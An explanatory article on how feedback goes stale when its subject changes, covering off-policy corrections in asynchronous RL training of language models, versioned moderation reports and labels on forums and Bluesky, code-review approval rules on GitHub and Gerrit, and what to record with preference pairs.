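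Some of the loss may come only from slower training. For PPO, win rate plotted against how far the policy had moved from its starting point fell on about the same curve for all values of N. Training with older samples moved along the curve more slowly, so it didn't get as far in the 256 updates each run had. Larger policies tolerated old samples better, but larger reward models made no difference.

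They then built a system in which the samples were always one update old. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained this way won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, the same as with ordinary training, and training took 38% less time. On school maths problems, a smaller model got 52.6% right after 129 minutes of this asynchronous training and 52.2% after 218 minutes of ordinary training. A lag of one update therefore does not seem to reduce performance.

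The reward model in the chatbot experiment was a further, much older source of staleness. It was trained on comparisons of the original model's answers and stayed fixed throughout. Using only fresh samples would not have solved this, because the same reward model would still have scored them.

### How old can a sample be?

Developers can cap the lag, return to fresh samples at every iteration, or change the training formula to tolerate older samples, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026). Changing the formula is the most attractive option if it works, because no processor has to wait.

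The formulas start from the probability of each token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. This ratio is 1 for a fresh sample and moves away from 1 as the model changes. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage depends on its score relative to the group's average. GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio, but once the ratio has passed a limit, it stops pushing the token's probability further in the same direction. This clipping prevents large, risky updates. With old samples, many tokens are already past the limit when training begins, so they contribute nothing to the update. *BAPO* (2025) reports that as samples get older, GRPO clips more tokens, becomes less stable and loses variety in its answers more quickly.

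Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) asked whether old samples were uninformative or GRPO was failing to use them well. When they trained on samples 256 updates old without clipping, the model at first did much better than with clipping, and sometimes as well as with fresh samples, but then training collapsed. They call this "prosperity before collapse" and conclude that the old samples contain enough information, but that a few extreme ratios eventually make training collapse. They also found that many of the tokens GRPO clips occur at points where the model was uncertain, which often matter most in a chain of reasoning.

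The paper's method, M2PO, limits the second moment of the ratios (the average of their squares) over a whole batch. Suppose four tokens from a successful answer have ratios of 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 8. If GRPO's limit is 1.2, it excludes both the 1.3 and the 8. The average of the four squares is about 16.9, almost entirely because of the 8. Without that token it falls to about 1.2, so a limit of 2 on the average would exclude only the 8 and keep the 1.3 for training. Training with M2PO on samples at least 256 updates old was stable and matched the average accuracy of training on fresh samples across eight maths tests.

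*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later introduced a method that beat M2PO by 1.4 points in the paper's most off-policy test. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) instead attributes the failure to drift in the later parts of answers with negative advantages, and corrects it without calculating a second moment. In experiments from *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, runs with different random seeds followed nearly identical curves and collapsed on the same batch, so the collapse doesn't seem to be due to chance.

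The figure of 256 updates is weak evidence of how long human comparisons stay valid. In the maths tasks, a program can check the final answer, and a correct answer stays correct whichever version of the model wrote it. Training on these tasks also uses no reward model that could misdirect it. The number of updates is a poor measure of age too, since 256 small updates may change a model less than one commercial release does.

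### Old because of writing or old because of waiting

A sample can age while the model is still writing it or while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, separate the two. For an answer of T tokens, let v_t be the version that wrote token t, c the version in training when the answer was finished, and j the version that finally learns from it. Then

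average lag = (1/T) × Σ(c − v_t) + (j − c)

where the first term is the lag from writing and the second the lag from waiting. Suppose version 10 writes the first half of an answer and version 12 the second half. The trainer has reached version 13 when the answer is finished and version 18 when it uses it. The halves are 8 and 6 versions old, an average of 7. Writing accounts for 2 of these and waiting for 5.

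A developer can reduce the waiting lag by discarding surplus answers. If answers arrive faster than the trainer can use them, a longer queue only makes every answer older. However, discarding answers by total age tends to remove long ones, which hard problems often need, so the model would train mostly on easy problems. A company introduces a similar bias when it throws away ratings of edited answers.

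Li and colleagues therefore built a method called PACE. If the queue is longer than its target, PACE discards roughly the excess, so with 150 answers and a target of 100 it would aim to reject a third. It chooses which answers to discard by their lag, counting the waiting lag in full but reducing the writing lag if the updated model gives the words already written about the same probability as before. An answer that took a long time to write can stay in the queue if the updates haven't made its early part unlikely.

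The table gives the average accuracy on six maths competitions, at each method's best point in the first 300 training steps:

| Method | One answer per problem, Qwen3-8B | Several steps with code, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with fresh samples | 41.07% | 45.06% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| M2PO | 38.82% | 39.07% |
| Filter by total age | 39.20% | 45.82% |
| PACE | 41.29% | 47.91% |

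Here M2PO recovered only part of what asynchronous training had lost, even though the samples were far less than 256 updates old. PACE did slightly better than training on fresh samples, and a step took 28 seconds instead of 97. Most of the improvement on the coding task came from discarding old surplus answers, since filtering by total age had already reached 45.82%. Reporting each method's best result makes their peak performance easy to compare, but would hide any later collapse.

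### Stale estimates of what happens next

Even after correcting for a sample's age, the judgement attached to it can be wrong for the current model. As with the robot and its drill, the advantage of a step depends on what the model does afterwards, and the old model wrote everything that follows that step in a stored answer.

Suppose a model can solve a maths problem by setting up an equation or by trial and error, which works 40% of the time. The old model was bad at algebra, so setting up an equation led to a correct answer only 20% of the time. The new model is good at algebra and would succeed with the equation 90% of the time. The old model's stored answers still make the equation look like a bad first step. If developers adjust only for how often the new model would choose the equation, they change how strongly training discourages that choice, but training still discourages it.

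*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage staleness and corrects it by also weighting the later steps. Successful algebra has become 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely, and failed algebra 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 times as likely. Counting each stored success 4.5 times gives an estimated success rate of 0.2 × 4.5 = 90%, which is right for the new model. Such weights make training noisy, so COPC limits them. With limits of 0.5 and 2, successes and failures in the example would get equal total weight, and the estimate would be 50%. That is still too low, but high enough to rank the equation above trial and error.

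In the paper's experiments, adding this second correction raised the average score from 48.11 to 50.29 on maths and from 40.80 to 44.57 on questions that required searching for information. Training stayed stable when samples were 64 updates old, and each step was about 1.7 times as fast as in ordinary training. On the search questions, most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training, and COPC without the second correction also got much worse.

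The two corrections affect each other. Hu and colleagues found that loosening the limits on the later weights improved the results when they were strict about which tokens could influence the policy, but made the results worse when they were lenient. Developers who tune one correction and then the other may therefore settle on a bad combination.

*BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the value model, which many systems train alongside the policy to predict how well an answer will turn out. The value model learns from stored answers, so it predicts the old policy's results. Subtracting these predictions from the actual scores gives biased advantages. The bias is largest near the start of an answer, when the old policy's habits still affect the whole of the rest. Methods that adjust only the policy's updates don't remove this bias.

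One correction is to multiply the weights of all the tokens that follow, but over a long answer the product can shrink almost to nothing. The final score then has hardly any influence on the early tokens, where it matters most. BRACE multiplies the weights only within a short window after each token and uses the answer's actual result beyond that. It had the best result on 13 of 16 measures across four tasks, remained stable with samples 50 updates old, and ran each step 2.46 times as fast as ordinary training. Past the window, though, a token still gets credit or blame for what the old model went on to write. A longer window would correct more of this but would make training noisier.

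## Recording which version was judged

Several methods of correcting for old training data need the probability the old model gave to each answer, and a moderator dealing with an edited post needs the wording the reader saw. Both are hard to work out afterwards, so the software has to record the judged version when the verdict comes in. It can store a time, a version number, a fingerprint of the text or the whole text.

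Suppose a forum post reads "Sam is an idiot. Use the 8 mm key." A reader reports it, and the author then deletes the first sentence.

| Stored with the report | What a moderator can recover | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The version online at that time, if the forum has a full history | The history has gaps, clocks disagree, or the reader opened the page earlier |
| Version number | The exact version, if the forum still has it | The forum deletes old versions or changes the text without changing the number |
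| Content hash | Whether a given text is the one the reader saw | No copy of that text survives |
| Snapshot | The text itself | The complaint depends on something outside the text, such as a linked page |

A recorded time is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. Suppose the server that logs edits runs 30 seconds fast. The author removes the insult at 12:02:00, but the log shows 12:02:30. Someone who reports the clean post at 12:02:10 for another reason will seem to have reported the insult. The recorded time also has to be when the text appeared on the reader's screen, since the reader may have had the page open for an hour before reporting the post.

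Version numbers don't depend on clocks, but they identify a text only if the number changes whenever the text does. If an author posts an insult and edits it out within Discourse's grace period, both texts are version 1. Model names have the same problem. OpenAI kept the name GPT-6 Sol after fixing the model's understanding of images, so the name no longer identified one version.

A content hash changes whenever the text does, even if nobody remembers to update a version number. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and adding a full stop gives a completely different one. But nobody can turn the hash back into the text, and comparing two hashes doesn't show whether the author added a full stop or an insult. If Sam's critic puts the insult back, the hash will again match the one in the report, provided that it covers only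 the wording and not also the time of the last edit.

Of the four, only a snapshot preserves the evidence by itself. Text takes little space (a million 2,000-character reports need about 2 gigabytes), but images and video take far more. A forum can save space by combining snapshots with hashes. If 500 readers report a post that has had three wordings, the forum stores 500 hashes but only three copies of the text. This also addresses the Discourse developer's worry that one stored copy wouldn't match everybody's complaint. If a post contains somebody's home address, moderators have to black out one copy of that wording instead of hundreds.

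Deleting the snapshot and keeping the hash doesn't always protect privacy. Someone who knows the whole deleted text except for a house number between 1 and 500 can hash all 500 possibilities and see which one matches. A forum that deletes a snapshot for privacy reasons should therefore also delete the hash or restrict access to it.

### Likes, reports and labels on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky runs on an open standard called the AT Protocol. Each post has an address that stays the same and a content hash that changes when the author edits it. The protocol's *Data Model* explains that software can use a hash to verify a copy from an untrusted source, but not to find the content. If a reader saved the complete record of a post before the author changed it, anyone could check that copy against the hash in an old like, which they couldn't do with a screenshot.

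A like contains its creation time and a "strong reference" to the post, which consists of the post's address and hash. According to atproto_client's *com.atproto.moderation.create_report*, a report's subject is either a whole account or a strong reference to one record, such as a post.

A moderation service can publish a label such as "spam", and apps can use it to hide a post or warn readers. According to atproto's *Labels*, every label has a source, an address, a value and a creation time. The service may add a hash, which limits the label to one version, and an expiry time. It can retract a label by publishing another with the same source, address and value and a mark that cancels the first.

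Suppose a service labels the post "The clinic is open on Sundays" as misleading, and the author then changes "open" to "closed". The label is now attached to a true statement. If the label has a hash, an app can tell that it was for the earlier wording.

But including the hash can make a label easy to evade. A scammer could add a full stop to a post labelled "scam", and the label would no longer apply because the post would have a new hash. To prevent this, a service could include the hash but have apps keep showing the label after an edit until somebody has checked the new version. The service would also know to check the clinic's correction. A hash of one version would make little sense for a label on a whole account.

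Expiry times are a poor substitute for this check. If labels expire after a month, a corrected post keeps its label for the rest of the month, and a scam that nobody has edited loses its label when the month ends. Retraction works if the service notices the correction. Retracting a "misleading" label doesn't assert the opposite, so it doesn't certify that the clinic is closed.

The format also makes it hard to keep separate verdicts on several versions. For each combination of source, address and value, only the most recent label is current. If the service labels both the first and third versions of a post "misleading", the newer label replaces the older one, even if each has its own hash. Creation times also don't reliably show whether a label came before an edit, since, according to atproto, nobody verifies them by default.

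Recording a hash helps only if the software that reads the record uses it. phil (2025) reported in *A real-world survey of cross-record references in atproto* that Constellation, an index of links between records, stored the addresses in strong references but not the hashes. If an author rewrote a post, such an index would count likes for both versions together, even though the hash in each like identified the version that was liked. Similarly, if an app stored reports by address alone, a moderator would have to infer the reported version from the time of the report.

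The hashes also remain after the texts they identify are gone. *Adding Record Editing with History to ATProtocol* (2025) explains that an author's server keeps only the current version of each record. After an edit, likes and reposts stay attached to the address, but their hashes refer to a text that the server no longer has. The server discards old versions by design, because users want to be able to delete what they wrote and the network has to be able to remove illegal content.

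The same article describes a workaround in which the software copies the old post to a new record before each edit and links the two. When the author deletes the post, the software deletes the copies as well. This works well enough for honest authors, but the copies are weak evidence if an author is dishonest. A copy's hash doesn't match the original's, because the software adds a link and changes the update time. The author can also alter the copy later, so moderators need a history that the author doesn't control.

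### Should Bluesky have an edit button?

For years Bluesky avoided most of these problems by ignoring edits and showing the original post. Suder (2025) described a partial exception, the app Skeets, which could delete a post and recreate it at the same address within ten minutes of posting.

In 2026 Bluesky reconsidered whether to add an edit button. Its chief executive, Toni Schneider, said on Off Protocol's podcast *Not Just Us* that when a colleague asked users about one, roughly 40% of those who replied wanted it, 40% thought it would be a disaster and 20% didn't care. People who reply aren't a representative sample, but opposition was clearly widespread. Schneider personally wanted the button, mainly to fix typing errors. The problem was that an author could change what a message meant after someone had reposted it.

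*Three Layers of Post Editing in atproto* (Nighthaven, 2026) discussed a proposal to freeze the first version of a post and give it an "outdated" badge when the author publishes a newer one. Under this design, likes and quotations stay with the text people saw. Nighthaven argued that the badge must also appear wherever somebody has quoted the post, since people reading the quotation may never open the original. Without an edit button, authors who make a mistake have to delete the post and publish a correction elsewhere, and people who shared the mistake may not see the correction.

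Freezing the first version keeps the verdicts with the wording that people judged, but readers see the mistake first and have to follow the badge to the correction. Showing the latest version lets readers see the correction first, but likes given to the old wording then appear under the new wording. Nighthaven argues for a visible history because fact-checkers can't verify a correction without seeing the old wording, and this applies to both designs. Some history is already lost because certain apps let authors overwrite their posts before Bluesky had a way to keep earlier versions. Nighthaven left open whether deleting a post should also delete its old versions.

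Bluesky's developers appear to have chosen to show the latest version of a post while tightly limiting edits. Morrisey (2026), in *Post editing is coming to Bluesky*, examined code the developers had published by early December. It would allow one edit within five minutes of posting. Users could change the text, image descriptions and language setting, but not the images or links, and accounts less than a week old couldn't edit at all. Readers would see a pencil icon leading to the earlier version, and anyone reading a quotation of the post would be told if it had been edited since it was quoted. Moderators would see every version and which one each report was about. The developers had not set a release date.

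With one edit allowed, a post would have at most two versions, so reports would be simple to sort. But these limits apply only to Bluesky's own service. The author's server accepts any change, and Bluesky drops those that break its rules. An author could add an insult an hour after posting, and users of another app might see it although Bluesky's users wouldn't. If someone using the other app reported the post to Bluesky, the hash in the report would match neither version in Bluesky's history. The moderators would at least know that the reader had seen something else, whereas a report with only an address would look baseless.

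### Approvals of code that changes

Programmers have more experience than social networks with deciding which judgements still apply after an edit. On GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, a programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", and reviewers approve it before somebody merges it into the main program. The reviewers mostly read the diff, a list of the lines the change adds and removes.

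GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that cancels stale approvals. GitHub records the diff as it stood when the reviewer approved it and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes. Nobody can then merge the change until someone approves it again. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that without this requirement, an attacker could get a harmless change approved and add dangerous code just before the merge.

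The setting also cancels valid approvals. Suppose a reviewer approves a change but asks the programmer to fix a typo in a code comment. Fixing it changes the diff, so GitHub dismisses the approval and the reviewer has to approve the change again.

GitHub offers a compromise in which old approvals stay, but someone other than the last person to change the code must approve the latest version. This saves work when a large change has many reviewers. It is less safe than dismissing old approvals, because that one person may check only the newest lines while the other approvals cover code that has since changed. GitHub recommends dismissing old approvals for projects worried about attackers.

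An approval can also lapse when the pull request hasn't changed but the main program has. GitHub compares a pull request with its merge base, the last version that it has in common with the main program. In *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub announced that a new merge base would make earlier approvals stale, though most would survive if it introduced no new changes. But Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline* describes a team that approves several pull requests, merges one and finds that GitHub has invalidated the approvals of all the others, even though they haven't changed.

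Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals*, an add-on for GitHub, dismisses an approval only if the diff has changed. This avoids much repeated work but misses some problems. Suppose a reviewer approves a line that calls charge(20) to charge a customer £20. Before anyone merges it, another programmer changes the charge function to take pence instead of pounds. The approved line hasn't changed, so the approval stands, but the customer will now be charged 20p.

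Gerrit, a code-review program, deals with this by treating people's approvals and test results differently. Each upload of a change is a new version with its own number, and Gerrit copies a vote to the next version only if the difference between the two meets a condition. These are the default rules for a reviewer's approval and for a program's report that the tests passed:

| What changed | Reviewer's approval | Test result |
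|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the version's identifier | Copied | Copied |
| Only the written description of the change | Not copied | Copied |
| Only the program underneath it, with no conflicts | Copied | Not copied |
| The change itself | Not copied | Not copied |

Rewording the description can't affect whether the tests pass, but it may affect whether a reviewer agrees with the purpose of the change. A new version of the underlying program may break the code even though the reviewer would see the same diff. In the shop example, Gerrit would keep the human approval and require the tests to be run again, which would catch the mistake if they checked the amount charged. Repeating a test is usually much less work than having a person reread the code.

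In Gerrit, negative votes last longer than positive ones. A reviewer's strongest objection, −2, blocks every later version until the reviewer changes it, while a +2 counts only if it applies to the latest version. This makes sense if merging bad code is worse than delaying good code, though a programmer who has fixed the problem must then wait for the reviewer to return. When Gerrit doesn't copy a vote to a new version, it notifies the programmer and puts the change back on the voter's review list. Stack Exchange's voting system lacks this step.

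Identical text isn't always enough to carry a verdict over. GitHub used to combine approvals from separate pull requests that contained the same code and had the same destination. A change could therefore be merged even if none of its pull requests had enough approvals of its own. Since 2023, an approval has counted only for the pull request where the reviewer gave it.

### Keep, expire, down-weight or ask again

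Let p be the chance that an edit would change the verdict, W the cost of acting on a wrong verdict and R the cost of asking the judge again. Asking again is worthwhile if

p × W > R

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to reread a change to a payment system, and a mistake would take 2,000 minutes to repair. A second review is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.25% chance that it would change the verdict. Now suppose a misplaced upvote on a forum wastes half a minute of other readers' time, and contacting the voter takes a minute. Asking the voter again isn't worthwhile even if the edit is certain to change the vote. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why code-review programs cancel approvals while Stack Exchange keeps votes.

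The formula leaves out the effect of asking too often. A reviewer who has to approve the same code five times because of spelling corrections may stop reading it, and the project then no longer gets the benefit that p × W measures. Reviewers also waver, so a different answer the second time can be mistaken for a sign that the first was stale.

Reducing the weight of old verdicts suits votes better than approvals, because half an approval doesn't help anyone decide whether to merge. In the earlier example, answer A's votes added up to −18 before its correction and +20 after it, while answer B had a score of +10. If old votes have weight w, A's score is 20 − 18w, so A overtakes B with +11 when w is 0.5 but stays behind with +9.2 when w is 0.6. The ranking therefore depends on a number that the forum has to guess. The importance weights used for preference pairs are less arbitrary because developers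 calculate them from known probabilities.

Authors can also exploit such a rule. If every edit halves the weight of earlier votes, someone with a score of −18 can reduce it to −2.25 by adding three full stops one at a time. A vandal could shrink a rival's good score in the same way. To prevent this, the forum has to ignore trivial edits, but neither a hash nor a count of changed characters can identify them. A cautious forum could automatically ignore only changes to spaces and line breaks and have a person review other edits, at least for posts with many votes. Even that would be unsafe for Python code, where the spaces at the start of a line can change what a program does.

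Expiry dates are most useful when feedback goes stale for reasons that no version record can show. For example, a Stack Overflow answer may be unedited but recommend a function that has since been removed. An expiry date would at least prompt somebody to check. For edited texts and updated models, an expiry date is usually a bad guess at when the change will happen.

Whichever rule a site uses, it should keep each original verdict with the version that was judged, and decide separately whether that verdict still counts. Then a harmless edit can't destroy valid verdicts. If the author restores the old wording, the site can count the old verdicts again. If the rule turns out to be too strict, the site can change the rule and recalculate the scores.

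### A record for a moderation report

In the post about the 8 mm key, suppose the reader opens the page at 12:01, the author deletes the insult at 12:02 and the reader sends the report at 12:03. A moderator decides the case at 12:40. A complete record would look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Field | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Post's address | Post 4817 | Connecting the report to another post |
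| Hash of the text on the reader's screen | 9c41… | Assuming that the reader reported the clean version |
| Snapshot of that text | "Sam is an idiot. Use the 8 mm key." | Losing the evidence after an edit or deletion |
| Address and hash of the post it replied to | Post 4811, e07b… | Misreading a reply because somebody changed the post above it |
| Time the page opened and time of the report | 12:01:10, 12:03:05 | Mistaking a correction made before the report for a response to it |
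| Reason and highlighted words | Insult, "Sam is an idiot" | Treating the complaint as criticism of the advice |
| Hash of the text the moderator saw, and time of the decision | 52d8…, 12:40:00 | Applying a dismissal to an insult that the author puts back later |
| Version of the forum's rules | March 2026 | Mistaking a change of rules for an inconsistent decision |
| Deletion date for the snapshot | 30 days after the last chance to appeal | Keeping private information indefinitely |

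The reader's browser should send the hash, and the forum should find the matching text in its own history. A dishonest reader then can't invent an insult, because no stored version would match it. This works only if the forum keeps every wording it has shown to readers, including those from a grace period, for at least a few days.

The hash of the text shown to the moderator also prevents them from approving wording they haven't seen. If the author edits the post while the moderator is reading it, the post's current hash won't match the earlier one when the moderator clicks "approve". The software can then show the new wording and ask for another decision.

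Recording the version of the parent post matters when a reply makes no sense alone. Suppose someone writes "I completely agree" under a post about bicycle keys, and its author then replaces the post with a racist joke. The reply hasn't changed, but it now looks like support for the joke. Bluesky's replies contain strong references to both the parent post and the post that started the discussion, so an app could detect the change.

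### A record for a preference pair

A preference pair already contains the texts, but developers need more information to decide how to use it after the model has changed. Suppose two versions of a chatbot answer a question about removing a bicycle pedal, and a rater prefers answer A:

| Field | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with earlier messages and the company's hidden instructions | "How do I remove a pedal?" | Judging an answer by a request that the model didn't receive |
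| Exact text of both answers | A and B in full | Attaching the label to an edited or regenerated answer |
| Version of the model that wrote each answer | A: version 41, B: version 43 | Treating criticism of an old model as evidence about the current one |
| Log probability of each answer | A: −212.4, B: −198.7 | Giving the pair the wrong weight after training |
| Time the answers appeared | 09:14:05 | Missing a judgement made too quickly to be careful |
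| Time of the judgement | 09:15:20 | Placing the label before or after the wrong event, such as a change of rating software |
| Version of the rating guidelines | Version 12 | Mistaking new instructions for a change in people's taste |

The log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. Suppose the current model gives answer A a log probability of −209.4, which is 3 higher than version 41 gave it. The answer is now e³, or about 20, times as likely. Developers can't calculate this ratio unless they stored the old value or still have version 41. They also need to know the settings used to generate the answer, such as the temperature, which controls how varied a model's choices are. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities.

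Together, the two times show how long the rater took. If a rater chooses between two 400-word answers after three seconds, the label is probably careless, even if the model is recent. The times don't reliably show which guidelines the rater used, because a company may publish new guidelines at 09:00 while some raters work from the old page until the afternoon. The record should therefore include the version number of the guidelines the rater had, and the company should keep a copy of each version so that people can look it up later.

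Public preference data usually contains much less than this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's list of its typical contents includes no model versions, probabilities or guideline versions. It includes only one timestamp, which can't record both when the answers appeared and when the rater chose between them. Companies may keep fuller records than they publish.

Developers of asynchronous training systems already store some of the missing information. They record the probability each token had when it was sampled, because the systems need it to learn from samples that are only minutes old. Human comparisons stay in use for much longer and cost more to replace, so developers have a stronger reason to store the same information with them.

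Storing the probabilities takes little extra space. At 4 bytes per token, those for a 500-token answer take about 2 kilobytes, so a million pairs of answers need about 4 gigabytes. By comparison, one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. A company that didn't store the probabilities can calculate them later if it kept the old model and its settings.
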